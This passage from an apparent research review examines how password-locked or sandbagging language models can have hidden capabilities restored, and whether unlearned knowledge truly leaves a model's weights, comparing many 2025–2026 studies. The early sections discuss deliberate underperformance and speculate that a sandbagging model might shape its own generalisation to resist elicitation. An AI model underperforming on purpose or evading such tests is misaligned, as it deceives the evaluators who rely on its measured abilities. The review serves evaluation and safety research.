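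A few mediocre demonstrations can speed up reinforcement learning. Models first trained on some answers from Pythia-7B often reached high scores in fewer rounds. Grading on a continuous scale also sped up training, but on the programming task the scores eventually fell. GPT-3.5 graded the code for that task, and the answers it rated highest were not always correct.

Grading can therefore substitute for demonstrations, but it took tens of thousands of attempts to do what a few correct solutions could do. It also depends on the model occasionally succeeding by chance.

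### Later replications

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a December 2025 audit exercise in which one correct demonstration restored full performance in all the deliberately underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven newer models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on average. Values above 100% mean the restored model did slightly better than the locked model with its password.

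These locks were probably easier to undo than the ones from 2024. The password raised every model's score by at least 77 points, so each model must have scored 23% or less without it. Scoring below chance suggests that the models could still tell which answer was right, so restoration only had to change which one they gave. A model imitating Pythia may not work out the right answer at all.

Le and colleagues also restored the hidden answers without fine-tuning, by changing the model's internal activations to match those it has when it answers honestly. On two models, two examples of honest behaviour and two of underperformance recovered 97% of the gap. This is consistent with single letters being a slow way to restore a capability, since an activation vector contains thousands of numbers. But the honest examples came from running the model with its password, which an outside tester wouldn't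 have.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports much less reliable results from fine-tuning. Most of the models it tested had only a prompt that gave them a reason to answer wrongly, rather than a lock. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a small number of correct answers raised its average on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, from 18% to 77%, but with a spread of 32 points over five runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, four runs at about 91% and one at about 19% would produce these numbers. A tester who ran the experiment only once could easily have seen it fail.

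They also tested two Mistral models that another group had password-locked. According to Le and colleagues, the locked material was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The scores were:

| Locked model | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 39.2% | 28.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 21.5% | 17.8% | 51.4% |

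Prompting worked far better than fine-tuning here, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. The prompting scores show that the models still had much of the capability that fine-tuning failed to restore. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from MMLU, so poor transfer between subjects could be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, failed fine-tuning is weak evidence of erasure, even when the same method has worked on similar models.

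### Do the results carry over to other models?

A password-locked model keeps its capability because the data used to lock it include strong answers as well as weak ones, so locking continues to train the skill while also training the model to hide it. Unlearning usually includes no such training on the forget set. The experiments therefore show how many examples are needed to restore a capability that was never erased, and that number is probably close to the minimum.

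Greenblatt and colleagues accept that this practice may make the strong behaviour unusually easy to bring back. But one of their variations suggests that the model needn't have practised exactly the behaviour that returns. They trained a model to solve MATH problems well in English and badly in Spanish, with a different notation for formulas in each language. During locking, the model practised the underlying mathematics in English but never saw a correct Spanish solution. A few demonstrations were still enough for it to solve problems correctly in Spanish.

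The way a model is trained to hide a capability also affects how many examples are needed to bring it back. The researchers tested this by training small models of 18 million weights to apply a sequence of functions to four digits. For instance, function 3 turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and function 5 turns that into 0 0 7 9. When a model shows the weak behaviour, it treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. If function 5 is one of these, the digits stay at 0 9 0 7 after that step.

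Some of these models learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others learned both together from the start and needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Locks trained with more fine-tuning data were also harder to undo. All the models eventually recovered, and none needed many examples. But the capability was intact in every case, so needing four times as many examples does not by itself show that anything was erased.

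In a post about these experiments, Roger and Greenblatt caution that the transfer results may not hold for models that underperform on purpose. Training a password-locked model on algebra can also restore geometry because nothing in the model counteracts the restoration. A deliberately underperforming model might influence how it generalises from its training, and could improve on the demonstrated problems while still doing badly on the rest.

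## How much unlearned knowledge returns after retraining on part of it?

Unlike a password-locked model, an unlearned model has no password that reveals how much knowledge it still holds. If its accuracy returns after training on the forgotten facts, the training may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger rule this out by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

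### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test needs facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another. The experimenters divide these facts at random into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. They then retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

The facts Deeb and Roger used include Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man coming out in 1980. Relearning Pac-Man's release date gives no clue about when Juan Carlos became king. If a model relearns several hundred such dates (T) and then reliably picks the right years for the held-out events (V), those years must already have been in its weights. This argument fails if T contains facts related to those in V. For example, Franco died two days before Juan Carlos took the throne, so a model that had just relearned the year of Franco's death could work out the year Juan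 Carlos became king.

Retraining on some of the unlearned facts (T) can bring back the rest because the same unlearning run acted on both. If that run taught the model to avoid giving dates, training on some dates can undo the avoidance for all of them. If it instead removed every date from the weights, training on T restores only the dates in T.

Earlier tests measured how many training steps or examples a model needed to regain a forgotten topic. Deeb and Roger object that these counts have no baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model would learn the same material for the first time. Testers also had to choose between a training set too small to show much and a larger one that might contain the answers. When the facts are independent, testers can train a model on hundreds of examples without revealing any answers in V.

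### Full removal as zero mutual information

Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $Y$ the correct answer to one question, treated as a random quantity. In symbols, the definition of erasure that Deeb and Roger use is

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, because it would take many training runs in which history had gone differently. Accuracy on V provides a lower bound. For questions with four equally likely options and an accuracy of $a$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

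$$I \;\geq\; 2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3} \quad\text{bits per fact}$$

An accuracy of 70% means the weights contain at least 0.64 of the 2 bits in an answer. At 25%, which is chance, this lower bound is zero. The weights may then contain nothing about the answer, or they may contain information that the retraining failed to bring out.

Retraining is also only one way to attack an unlearned model. The goal that Deeb and Roger set for developers covers every attack $A$ that uses the weights and the facts in T:

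$$U^* = \arg\min_U\,\max_A\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The expectation averages over different ways of splitting the facts. The best attack achieves at least as much accuracy as retraining does. Deeb and Roger expect retraining could fail, for example, on a model that hides each fact in a different layer.

### The experiment on Llama 3 8B

Deeb and Roger ran the test on four sets of facts:

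| Set | Facts to unlearn | Where the model learned them | Data to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Five groups of subjects with little overlap | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous knowledge, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years | Extra fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU groups |

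Each set has five splits of 157 facts. Four splits form T, the 628 facts used for retraining, and the fifth is V. The researchers ran each test with two different choices of V and averaged the results. Many of the hazardous-knowledge questions overlapped, so to keep the facts independent, the researchers removed everything that looked similar, which left only 785 of 3,260 questions.

The facts were unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. The unlearning data consisted of plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the test covered knowledge of the facts and not just one phrasing of them. The main results come from models that lost at most 5% of their original accuracy on the retained material, such as a drop from 60% to no lower than 57%.

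The recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

If the original model scores 65% before retraining and 72% after it, and the unlearned model scores 65% after retraining, the recovery rate is 90% (65/72). Comparing the unlearned model with the original before retraining would wrongly suggest a full recovery.

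### How much pretrained knowledge came back?

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method on all three sets of pretrained facts. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in an RMU model that RMU's developers released, so the result probably isn't due to Deeb and Roger applying the method poorly.

The recovery rate includes correct guesses, however. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the retrained model has 81% of the original's above-chance accuracy. The rate is also less informative for unlearning by training on wrong answers, which lowered accuracy less than RMU and gradient difference did. Those two methods lowered accuracy a lot, so their high scores after retraining are strong evidence that most of the facts were only hidden.

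Sampling error in each accuracy is at most about 5.5 points. If the original score is 70%, an error that large in the numerator would move the recovery rate by 8 points. Some of the error cancels, though, because both models answer the same questions. An 88% recovery rate is therefore hard to distinguish from a rate in the mid-nineties, but it is far above the rate for a model without the facts. Deeb and Roger also chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on V, which raises the reported scores slightly.

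The unlearning methods might have failed because they had to preserve other knowledge. To check this, the researchers increased the strength of RMU on the Years set until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. Retraining also often worked when the unlearning loss had no term for preserving other knowledge.

A set of 628 questions probably contains tens of thousands of tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions in Llama 3's pretraining data. It is still large compared with the single demonstration that often restored a password-locked model's programming skill. The models locked on MMLU are a closer comparison because they also answered multiple-choice questions, and they needed a few hundred examples. Deeb and Roger kept T at the same size throughout, so their results show how much knowledge returns but not how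 few facts would have been enough.

### Why did invented birthdays stay forgotten?

The invented birthdays gave a different result. Llama 3 couldn't have seen them in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Retraining still recovered most of the accuracy after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

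A recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery. If the original model answered almost every birthday question correctly, that rate means an accuracy below 35%, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining.

Retraining might have missed birthdays that were still in the weights, so Deeb and Roger tested retraining on a model in which they had deliberately hidden the birthdays. They froze the second half of the network's layers while teaching the model the birthdays, so the facts had to be stored in the first half. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. The retain set was the birthdays of other invented people, so the model had to hide the dates person by person. The unlearned model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones.

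Retraining on T raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, so it can recover birthdays that were hidden individually. This makes it more likely that gradient difference erased most of the birthdays in the main experiment rather than hiding them. However, the test covered only one kind of hiding, with all the facts in one half of the network and all the changes in the other.

An earlier version of the experiment led to the opposite conclusion, because retraining recovered the information after unlearning. A reviewer's question about duplicates then led Deeb and Roger to discover that a few names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates with unique names, most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared. They don't explain why so few duplicates had such a large effect, but this is a good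 reason to check any T and V sets for overlap before trusting a high score.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so further training can easily reverse the change. Unlearned knowledge could also return because related facts remain in the model. Texts about Spain mention 1975 in many contexts, and unlearning a few sentences about Juan Carlos leaves the date of Franco's death in place. A model that can reconstruct the year Juan Carlos became king from facts like this still has information about it under the definition above. No other fact in the weights would help it reconstruct an invented birthday.

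A test on invented facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. Gradient difference appeared to erase the invented birthdays, but retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the three pretrained sets. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts, though they caution that they tried only one set of facts taught by fine-tuning. Invented facts remain popular because researchers can easily train a reference model that never saw them.

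### Eleven methods and fifty documents

Unlearning papers often use different amounts of retraining, which makes their results hard to compare. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gave every unlearned model the same retraining on 50 documents from the forget set. It tested 11 unlearning methods on four models and measured forgotten knowledge with WMDP. The table shows the results for eight of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model averaged 57.0% across WMDP's two subject areas and scored 65.7% on general questions.

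| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining | Share of the lost gap recovered | General accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 99% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 98% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 95% | 62.9% |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 38.8% | 56.1% | 95% | 60.8% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 110% | 64.1% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 25.8% | 0% | 24.0% |
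| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0% | 26.8% |
| LoKU+FILA (a LoRA method) | 23.5% | 24.6% | 3% | 25.3% |

Retraining undid nearly all of the effect of the five unlearning methods that had left general accuracy mostly intact. Almost no knowledge returned with the other three, but those methods had reduced the model to guessing on general questions too. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute these three methods' apparent resistance to this collapse.

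A collapsed model may still contain the knowledge. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on both kinds of questions, but retraining on the same 50 documents restored about 55% of its lost WMDP score. Deeb and Roger had similar success on the Years set after RMU had ruined the model's performance on the retained material. They searched for good training settings, while Ataee and Triantafillou used only one, so stronger retraining might also recover more from the collapsed Llama models.

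The other three methods hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP score, and retraining the resulting models moved it by no more than 0.6 points. The retraining documents therefore add little to a model that still has the knowledge. The experiment had no reference model without the knowledge, so we can't tell how much the documents would teach one. It also didn't separate the facts used for retraining from those in the test, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

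New learning probably explains only a small part of the recovery. RMU's gain amounts to more than 800 of the 3,260 test questions, and 50 documents are unlikely to contain that many answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also reports recovery after training on data that excludes the forgotten facts.

Results on the other models were mostly similar. Across all four models, 16 unlearned versions had lost at least five points on WMDP without a collapse in general accuracy. Retraining recovered between 72% and 114% of that loss, with a median of about 96%. On Qwen3-32B, ten of the 11 unlearning methods barely changed the score, so the tiny gains after retraining don't show how robust those methods are.

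Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the average squared gradient of each weight on the forget set. Across the 11 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the number of points recovered. This correlation partly reflects the difference between methods that had an effect and methods that had almost none, so it may not mean that gradients can predict recovery. Among the five methods that worked without a collapse, DPO changed the gradients most but recovered the fewest points, because it had removed the least.

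### Do newer unlearning methods lower the recovery?

Some methods from 2026 reduce recovery, but even very effective unlearning can be easy to reverse. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about the forgotten answers, up to a limit, while a constraint protects the rest of its knowledge. The paper tests this method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Its composite score is the harmonic mean of the model's performance on retained material, one minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and one minus the word overlap with those answers.

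BLADE's composite score averaged about 0.82 across two models and three sizes of forget set. On the smaller model, jailbreak prompts brought out the forgotten answers less than 3% of the time. But one pass of training over the whole forget set lowered the composite score by 69% on average, to roughly 0.25. The score of PDU, an earlier method, fell by 61%. SimNPO scored about 0.25 on the smaller model before any retraining, when it still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average probability of about 0.85.

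These figures come from a single run per setting, and the retraining data contained the tested answers. A model that had never seen the authors would also have learned some of the answers from it. The drop therefore shows that BLADE doesn't prevent relearning, but not how much knowledge was still hidden in the model after unlearning. Measuring that would have required retraining the reference model in the same way.

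*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrains unlearned models on the whole TOFU forget set and tracks how quickly their answers come to overlap with the correct ones. Models unlearned with its method, DareU, relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. A reference model trained without the forgotten authors learned the answers even more slowly, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained in the DareU model's weights.

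*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports results closer to the reference. Its method updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas the usual optimizer adjusts every entry separately. The researchers retrained the unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set and measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the first few words of an answer to produce the rest. For every unlearning objective they tried, whole-matrix updates left less of the material extractable after retraining. With NPO, extraction strength stayed close to that of a model trained only on the retained data.

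This is the best of the three results, but it depends on limited retraining. The paper suggests that its version of RMU moves the model's internal representations further from their original values, so undoing the change may take more fine-tuning. If so, the knowledge would be slower to recover but not necessarily erased. Results on facts taught by fine-tuning may also carry over poorly to pretrained knowledge, as the birthday results showed.

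*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the T and V test to the Years facts and to hazardous-knowledge questions. It argues that the rise in accuracy during retraining is misleading when models start from different scores. In the table above, for example, DPO gained only 5.9 points in retraining, but it had lost only 5.3 in unlearning. The paper therefore saves the model at many stages of unlearning, picks versions with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten facts, and compares their accuracy on V after retraining. Adding its technique, MCU, consistently lowered that accuracy, with similar harm to the model's general predictions. This is better evidence than a slower return of the training answers, because the retraining data didn't contain the facts in V. It shows that adding MCU improves an unlearning method, which is a lower standard than matching a model that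 never learned the facts.

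## Which examples restore the most, and can gradient similarity find them?

Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered most of the others. Training on data from outside the forget set can also restore forgotten material, an effect researchers call benign relearning. Some of these datasets restore a lot and others almost nothing, so a method that could tell them apart before training would be useful.

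### Shared topic or shared form?

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, attributes benign relearning to the topic of the retraining text. It retrains unlearned models on text with three levels of relevance to the forgotten topic. For a model that has unlearned answers about Harry Potter, the three levels are descriptions of Harry Potter, general text about wizards and magic, and meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. In BLUR's results, text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the forgotten answers.

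Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR trained for one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when training stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the highest score each one reached, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, the filler did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

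The filler result is weak evidence that knowledge came back, because it was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the original model's answer. Unlearning can damage a model's language as well as its knowledge, and training that repairs some of the language damage could raise the overlap without restoring any facts. Taking the highest score also favours datasets whose scores fluctuate a lot.

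The main experiment in the paper avoids this problem by checking for exact names. It uses TOFU, the benchmark about 200 invented authors, and a Llama-2-7B model that has unlearned ten of them. The test questions give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. Yoon and colleagues retrained the model on one of two datasets:

- **The topic set** has the remaining questions about the same authors, such as where each was born.
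- **The form set** asks for the full names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned.

They measured similarity of form by counting characters. If $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text $s_1$ into text $s_2$, then

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a text. "What is 48 + 27?" and "What is 52 − 17?" differ by four substitutions in 16 characters, so their similarity is 0.75. "Add 48 and 27." asks for the same sum as the first question, but their similarity is only 0.31. On this measure, the form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the topic set had 0.23.

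The form set restored more names than the topic set with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topic set restored no names even with long retraining, while the form set restored the names after a few updates. SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from the original model on the forget set, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but the form set still restored them fully.

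The topic set's failure is surprising because its text contains the missing names. One answer states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and the test asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. But a model that learns to give a birthplace for a name doesn't necessarily learn to give the name for a birthplace. The form set shares both the test's task and its wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A dataset that asked for other authors' names in very different words would help separate them.

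Yoon and colleagues point to another case in which topic mattered little. Deeb and Roger found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could restore unlearned answers about business. All the questions, however, had the same multiple-choice format.

### What the gradients showed

Yoon and colleagues also computed each dataset's average loss gradient in the unlearned model and compared it with the average gradient of the test questions and their answers. The cosine similarity was much higher for the form set than for the topic set with all three methods, so it correctly indicated which dataset would restore more names. A selector like LESS would probably have chosen the form set.

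This is encouraging for gradient selection, but the comparison covers only two datasets, which the researchers built to differ. It doesn't show that gradients can pick useful individual examples from a mixed pool. The target gradient also came from the test questions and their correct answers, which a tester would have to exclude when selecting data.

The structure of the answers helps explain the high cosine. A typical answer repeats the question's wording before it gives the name. In the answer about Al-Kuwaiti, his name makes up only three of the 22 words. Yoon and colleagues measured the ratio of the average loss on this repeated wording to the average loss on the names. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was mostly losing the sentence pattern rather than the names. Training on other authors' names restored the pattern, and the forgotten names came back with it.

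If this explanation is right, unlearning with varied wording should make the names harder to restore. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase the forget set, which lowered its similarity to the form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the form set no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of its other abilities, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original wording, though both scores are low.

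### When unrelated data restore little

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used methods similar to RMU to unlearn two fields of hazardous knowledge. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text restored very little of the knowledge, while retraining on a small amount of forget-set text or closely related text restored it fully.

Training on text from one of the unlearned fields could also restore knowledge of the other. One model's score on the biology questions had fallen from 63.9% to 26.8%, and training on the forgotten computer-security text raised it to 58.1%. Three variants of the model scored only 27.6% to 34.3% after the same training. Text can therefore restore knowledge of a different topic, but it isn't always enough that both were unlearned in the same run. The Wikipedia text differed from the forgotten material in both topic and form, so its failure doesn't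 show which of the two matters.

In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), one model's accuracy on unlearned facts rose to 58% after benign relearning, but in another test, training on part of the forget set restored little beyond the facts in that part.

The way gradients are computed may explain why training on irrelevant text can fail to restore a capability. In a fully connected layer, each weight's gradient is multiplied by the activation of its input, so if an input is inactive on the training text, the weights attached to it don't change. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distance Is Not Enough* that unlearning should survive training on retained data if it changes weights whose inputs are active only on the forgotten material. They note that this argument applies only to small changes and is weaker when the training data include forgotten material, which activates those inputs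 again.

Their experiments on TOFU show how much the data matter. The table gives the extraction strength of the forgotten answers for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three forget-set sizes. Higher values mean the model reproduces more of these answers. The last row is a reference model trained without the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Before retraining | Retain set only | Forget set only | Both |
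|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

Retraining on the retain set restored about as much as retraining on the forgotten answers, or more. The retain set contains questions in the same style about other invented authors, so the result fits the idea that shared form matters. The reference model barely improved on any of the datasets, so the unlearned models probably weren't learning the answers from scratch.

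On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, the retain set restored much less after NPO and RMU. Extraction strength rose from 0.082 to 0.108 with NPO and from 0.054 to 0.123 with RMU. Retraining the RMU model on both sets raised extraction strength to 0.755, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model, but the retain set alone recovered little of it.

### Does retraining reverse the removal?

Benign relearning could work in at least two ways. The removal might be so fragile that almost any change to the weights disrupts it, or retraining might push the weights back towards their original values. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares these explanations in networks small enough to read directly.

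Kodama and colleagues' two-layer networks learn logical formulas made of clauses. A clause might require that variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 all be true, and the whole formula is true if any of its clauses is. The weights show which neurons detect which clause. The researchers removed a clause in three ways, then retrained the network either on examples of that clause or only on examples of other clauses. The table shows how many epochs the network took to recognise the removed clause again in 80% of cases, with a limit of 60 epochs.

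| Removal method | Removed clause, median epochs | Other clauses, median epochs | Other clauses, runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | 100% |

The task-vector method trains the network further on the clause, then subtracts the weight change from the original network. Distillation trains another network to imitate the original, using only data without the clause. The distilled networks are a useful reference because their weights encode the clauses quite differently from the originals, and training them on other clauses never taught them the missing one. After gradient ascent or task-vector removal, the weights stayed very close to the originals, and training on other clauses often brought the missing one back.

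To see how the weights moved, Kodama and colleagues looked at each neuron's weights for the variables in one clause. Let $d_0$ be the difference between these weights in the original and erased networks, and let $d_f$ be the change during retraining. The parallel fraction is the share of the length of $d_f$ that lies along $d_0$:

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|} = \frac{|d_f\cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}$$

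A random change to four weights would give about 0.42 on average. After task-vector removal, the measured averages for the removed clause were between 0.97 and 1.00, even when the network retrained only on unrelated clauses. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift can't explain the recovery well.

The high scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The measure ignores the sign of the movement, so a change that deepened the removal would also score 1. The averages for clauses that nobody had tried to remove were nearly as high, at 0.91 to 1.00. This might be because all the variables in a clause play the same role. If removal lowers their weights by similar amounts and retraining raises them by similar amounts, the two changes will be parallel even if retraining has no special tendency to undo the removal. The return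 of the missing clause is good evidence that the old weights kept information about it, but how it returned is less certain. Language models may also behave differently from two-layer networks.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why later fine-tuning tends to reverse earlier fine-tuning. A training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. A behaviour that dominates the model's output therefore loses the most. Let $p$ be the probability of the original behaviour and $1-p$ the probability of the behaviour that replaced it. In the simplest version of the theory, the push back towards the original behaviour is proportional to

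$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{new}} - p\,C_{\text{old}}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the squared token probabilities within each behaviour. It equals 1 if a behaviour always uses the same token and is smaller if it uses many. A separate term describes the pull of the training data.

Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 and "unknown" with probability 0.9. Both values of $C$ are 1, and the push back is 0.8. If the model instead spread the 0.9 evenly over nine wrong answers, $C_{\text{new}}$ would be 1/9 and the push back would be zero. Unlearning that always produces the same replacement answer should therefore be easier to reverse. The theory might also help explain why Yoon and colleagues' paraphrases made unlearning last longer, if the varied wording led to more varied replacements.

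In the full theory, how training on one prompt changes the model's answer to another depends on inner products between the gradients of their token scores. Gradient similarity therefore affects both how strongly a training example reverses the removal and how strongly it shifts the model toward its own content. Huang and colleagues also predict that a model will relearn a weakened behaviour faster than it first learned it, and they report this in several settings, including the sentiment of generated text.

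### Selecting data that match a weight change

If restoring a capability reverses its removal, we could look for training examples whose updates point from the fine-tuned model's weights back to the original ones. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) presents SELECT, an algorithm for a closely related problem. Many developers release a model's weights before and after fine-tuning but not the fine-tuning data. SELECT searches a large collection of public text for examples that would turn the first model into the second.

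In restoration, the starting weights $\theta_u$ would belong to the removed model and the final weights $\theta_0$ to the original. The score of a candidate $z$ is then the inner product of its training step and the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla\ell(\theta_u; z)\cdot(\theta_0 - \theta_u)$$

SELECT needs no target examples, because the weight difference takes the place of the target gradient. It works as follows:

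1. The fine-tuned model labels the candidate texts.
2. SELECT creates artificial checkpoints at intervals along the straight line between the two models' weights.
3. At each checkpoint, it computes the last-layer gradient of every candidate and shortens it by random projection.
4. It adds candidates one at a time, so that their summed gradient points towards the fine-tuned weights.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on news, encyclopedia and film-review classification, and on general web text. For each method, they then chose 1,000 examples, retrained the starting model on them and averaged the results over three seeds. The candidates for classification were Wikipedia passages, so the relevant topics were mostly missing. The first three rows of the table show accuracy, and the last two show perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

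| Task | Random | Highest individual scores | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.31 | 9.93 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama-3.2-1B | 4.15 | 20.97 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT beat random selection on every task. It closed 33% to 64% of the accuracy gap between random data and the real training data, and just over three quarters of the perplexity gap. This shows that gradients can be used to find useful examples in largely off-topic text. But gradients weren't always necessary. On the 1-billion-weight model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT.

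Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than random selection on every task. Morris and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates, but their formula doesn't explain why SELECT avoids them. The formula maximizes the inner product of the summed gradients with a fixed vector, which equals the sum of the individual inner products, so it would select exactly the highest-scoring examples. Using the angle between the summed gradient and that vector would penalize duplicates, so SELECT presumably does something like this in practice.

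SELECT is of little direct use to an outside tester, because anyone who has the original weights already has the capability and doesn't need to restore it. The original model would also label the candidates, so its answers could teach the capability to a model that had truly lost it.

A developer does have both sets of weights, however, and could use SELECT to estimate how much a well-chosen dataset might restore before releasing the unlearned model. SELECT could also help someone repair a medical model's arithmetic, although the weight difference includes the medical training they want to keep. They would have to isolate the part of the difference that affects arithmetic. They could instead edit the weights directly, as Abro and Tahir do.

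### A direct test of LESS for restoration

The most informative experiment would deliberately remove a capability, then compare how much of it returns after training on a small set chosen by LESS with how much returns after training on random sets of the same size. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no such experiment.

*PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a fairly similar problem, but it repairs models after pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting weights, and it doesn't use gradients to choose the data. It groups instructions by meaning and measures how much the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's on each group. It then allocates training examples to the groups in proportion to those differences. If the average differences on arithmetic, coding and dates were 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, PASER would split 100 examples 60, 30 and 10. Within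 each group, it prefers examples that show a large difference and take little compute to train on, and it filters out examples that seem to conflict.

He and colleagues report that PASER restored pruned models' general capabilities better than random selection and standard ways of choosing instruction data, using 4% to 20% of the original data. This suggests selection can help repair a damaged model. But PASER, like SELECT, needs the original model, and pruning may damage a model very differently from fine-tuning.

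A direct test could use the arithmetic example from the beginning, with ten worked sums as the targets, and select 100 examples from a pool of 10,000. At least three design choices would remain open.

**Which checkpoint should supply the gradients?** The removed model is the natural choice, because restoration starts from its weights. A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model's arithmetic output is $g\,a$ and its output on dates is $g\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two skills and $g$ is a gate they share. The correct output is 1 in both cases, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradients with respect to $(g, a, b)$ are

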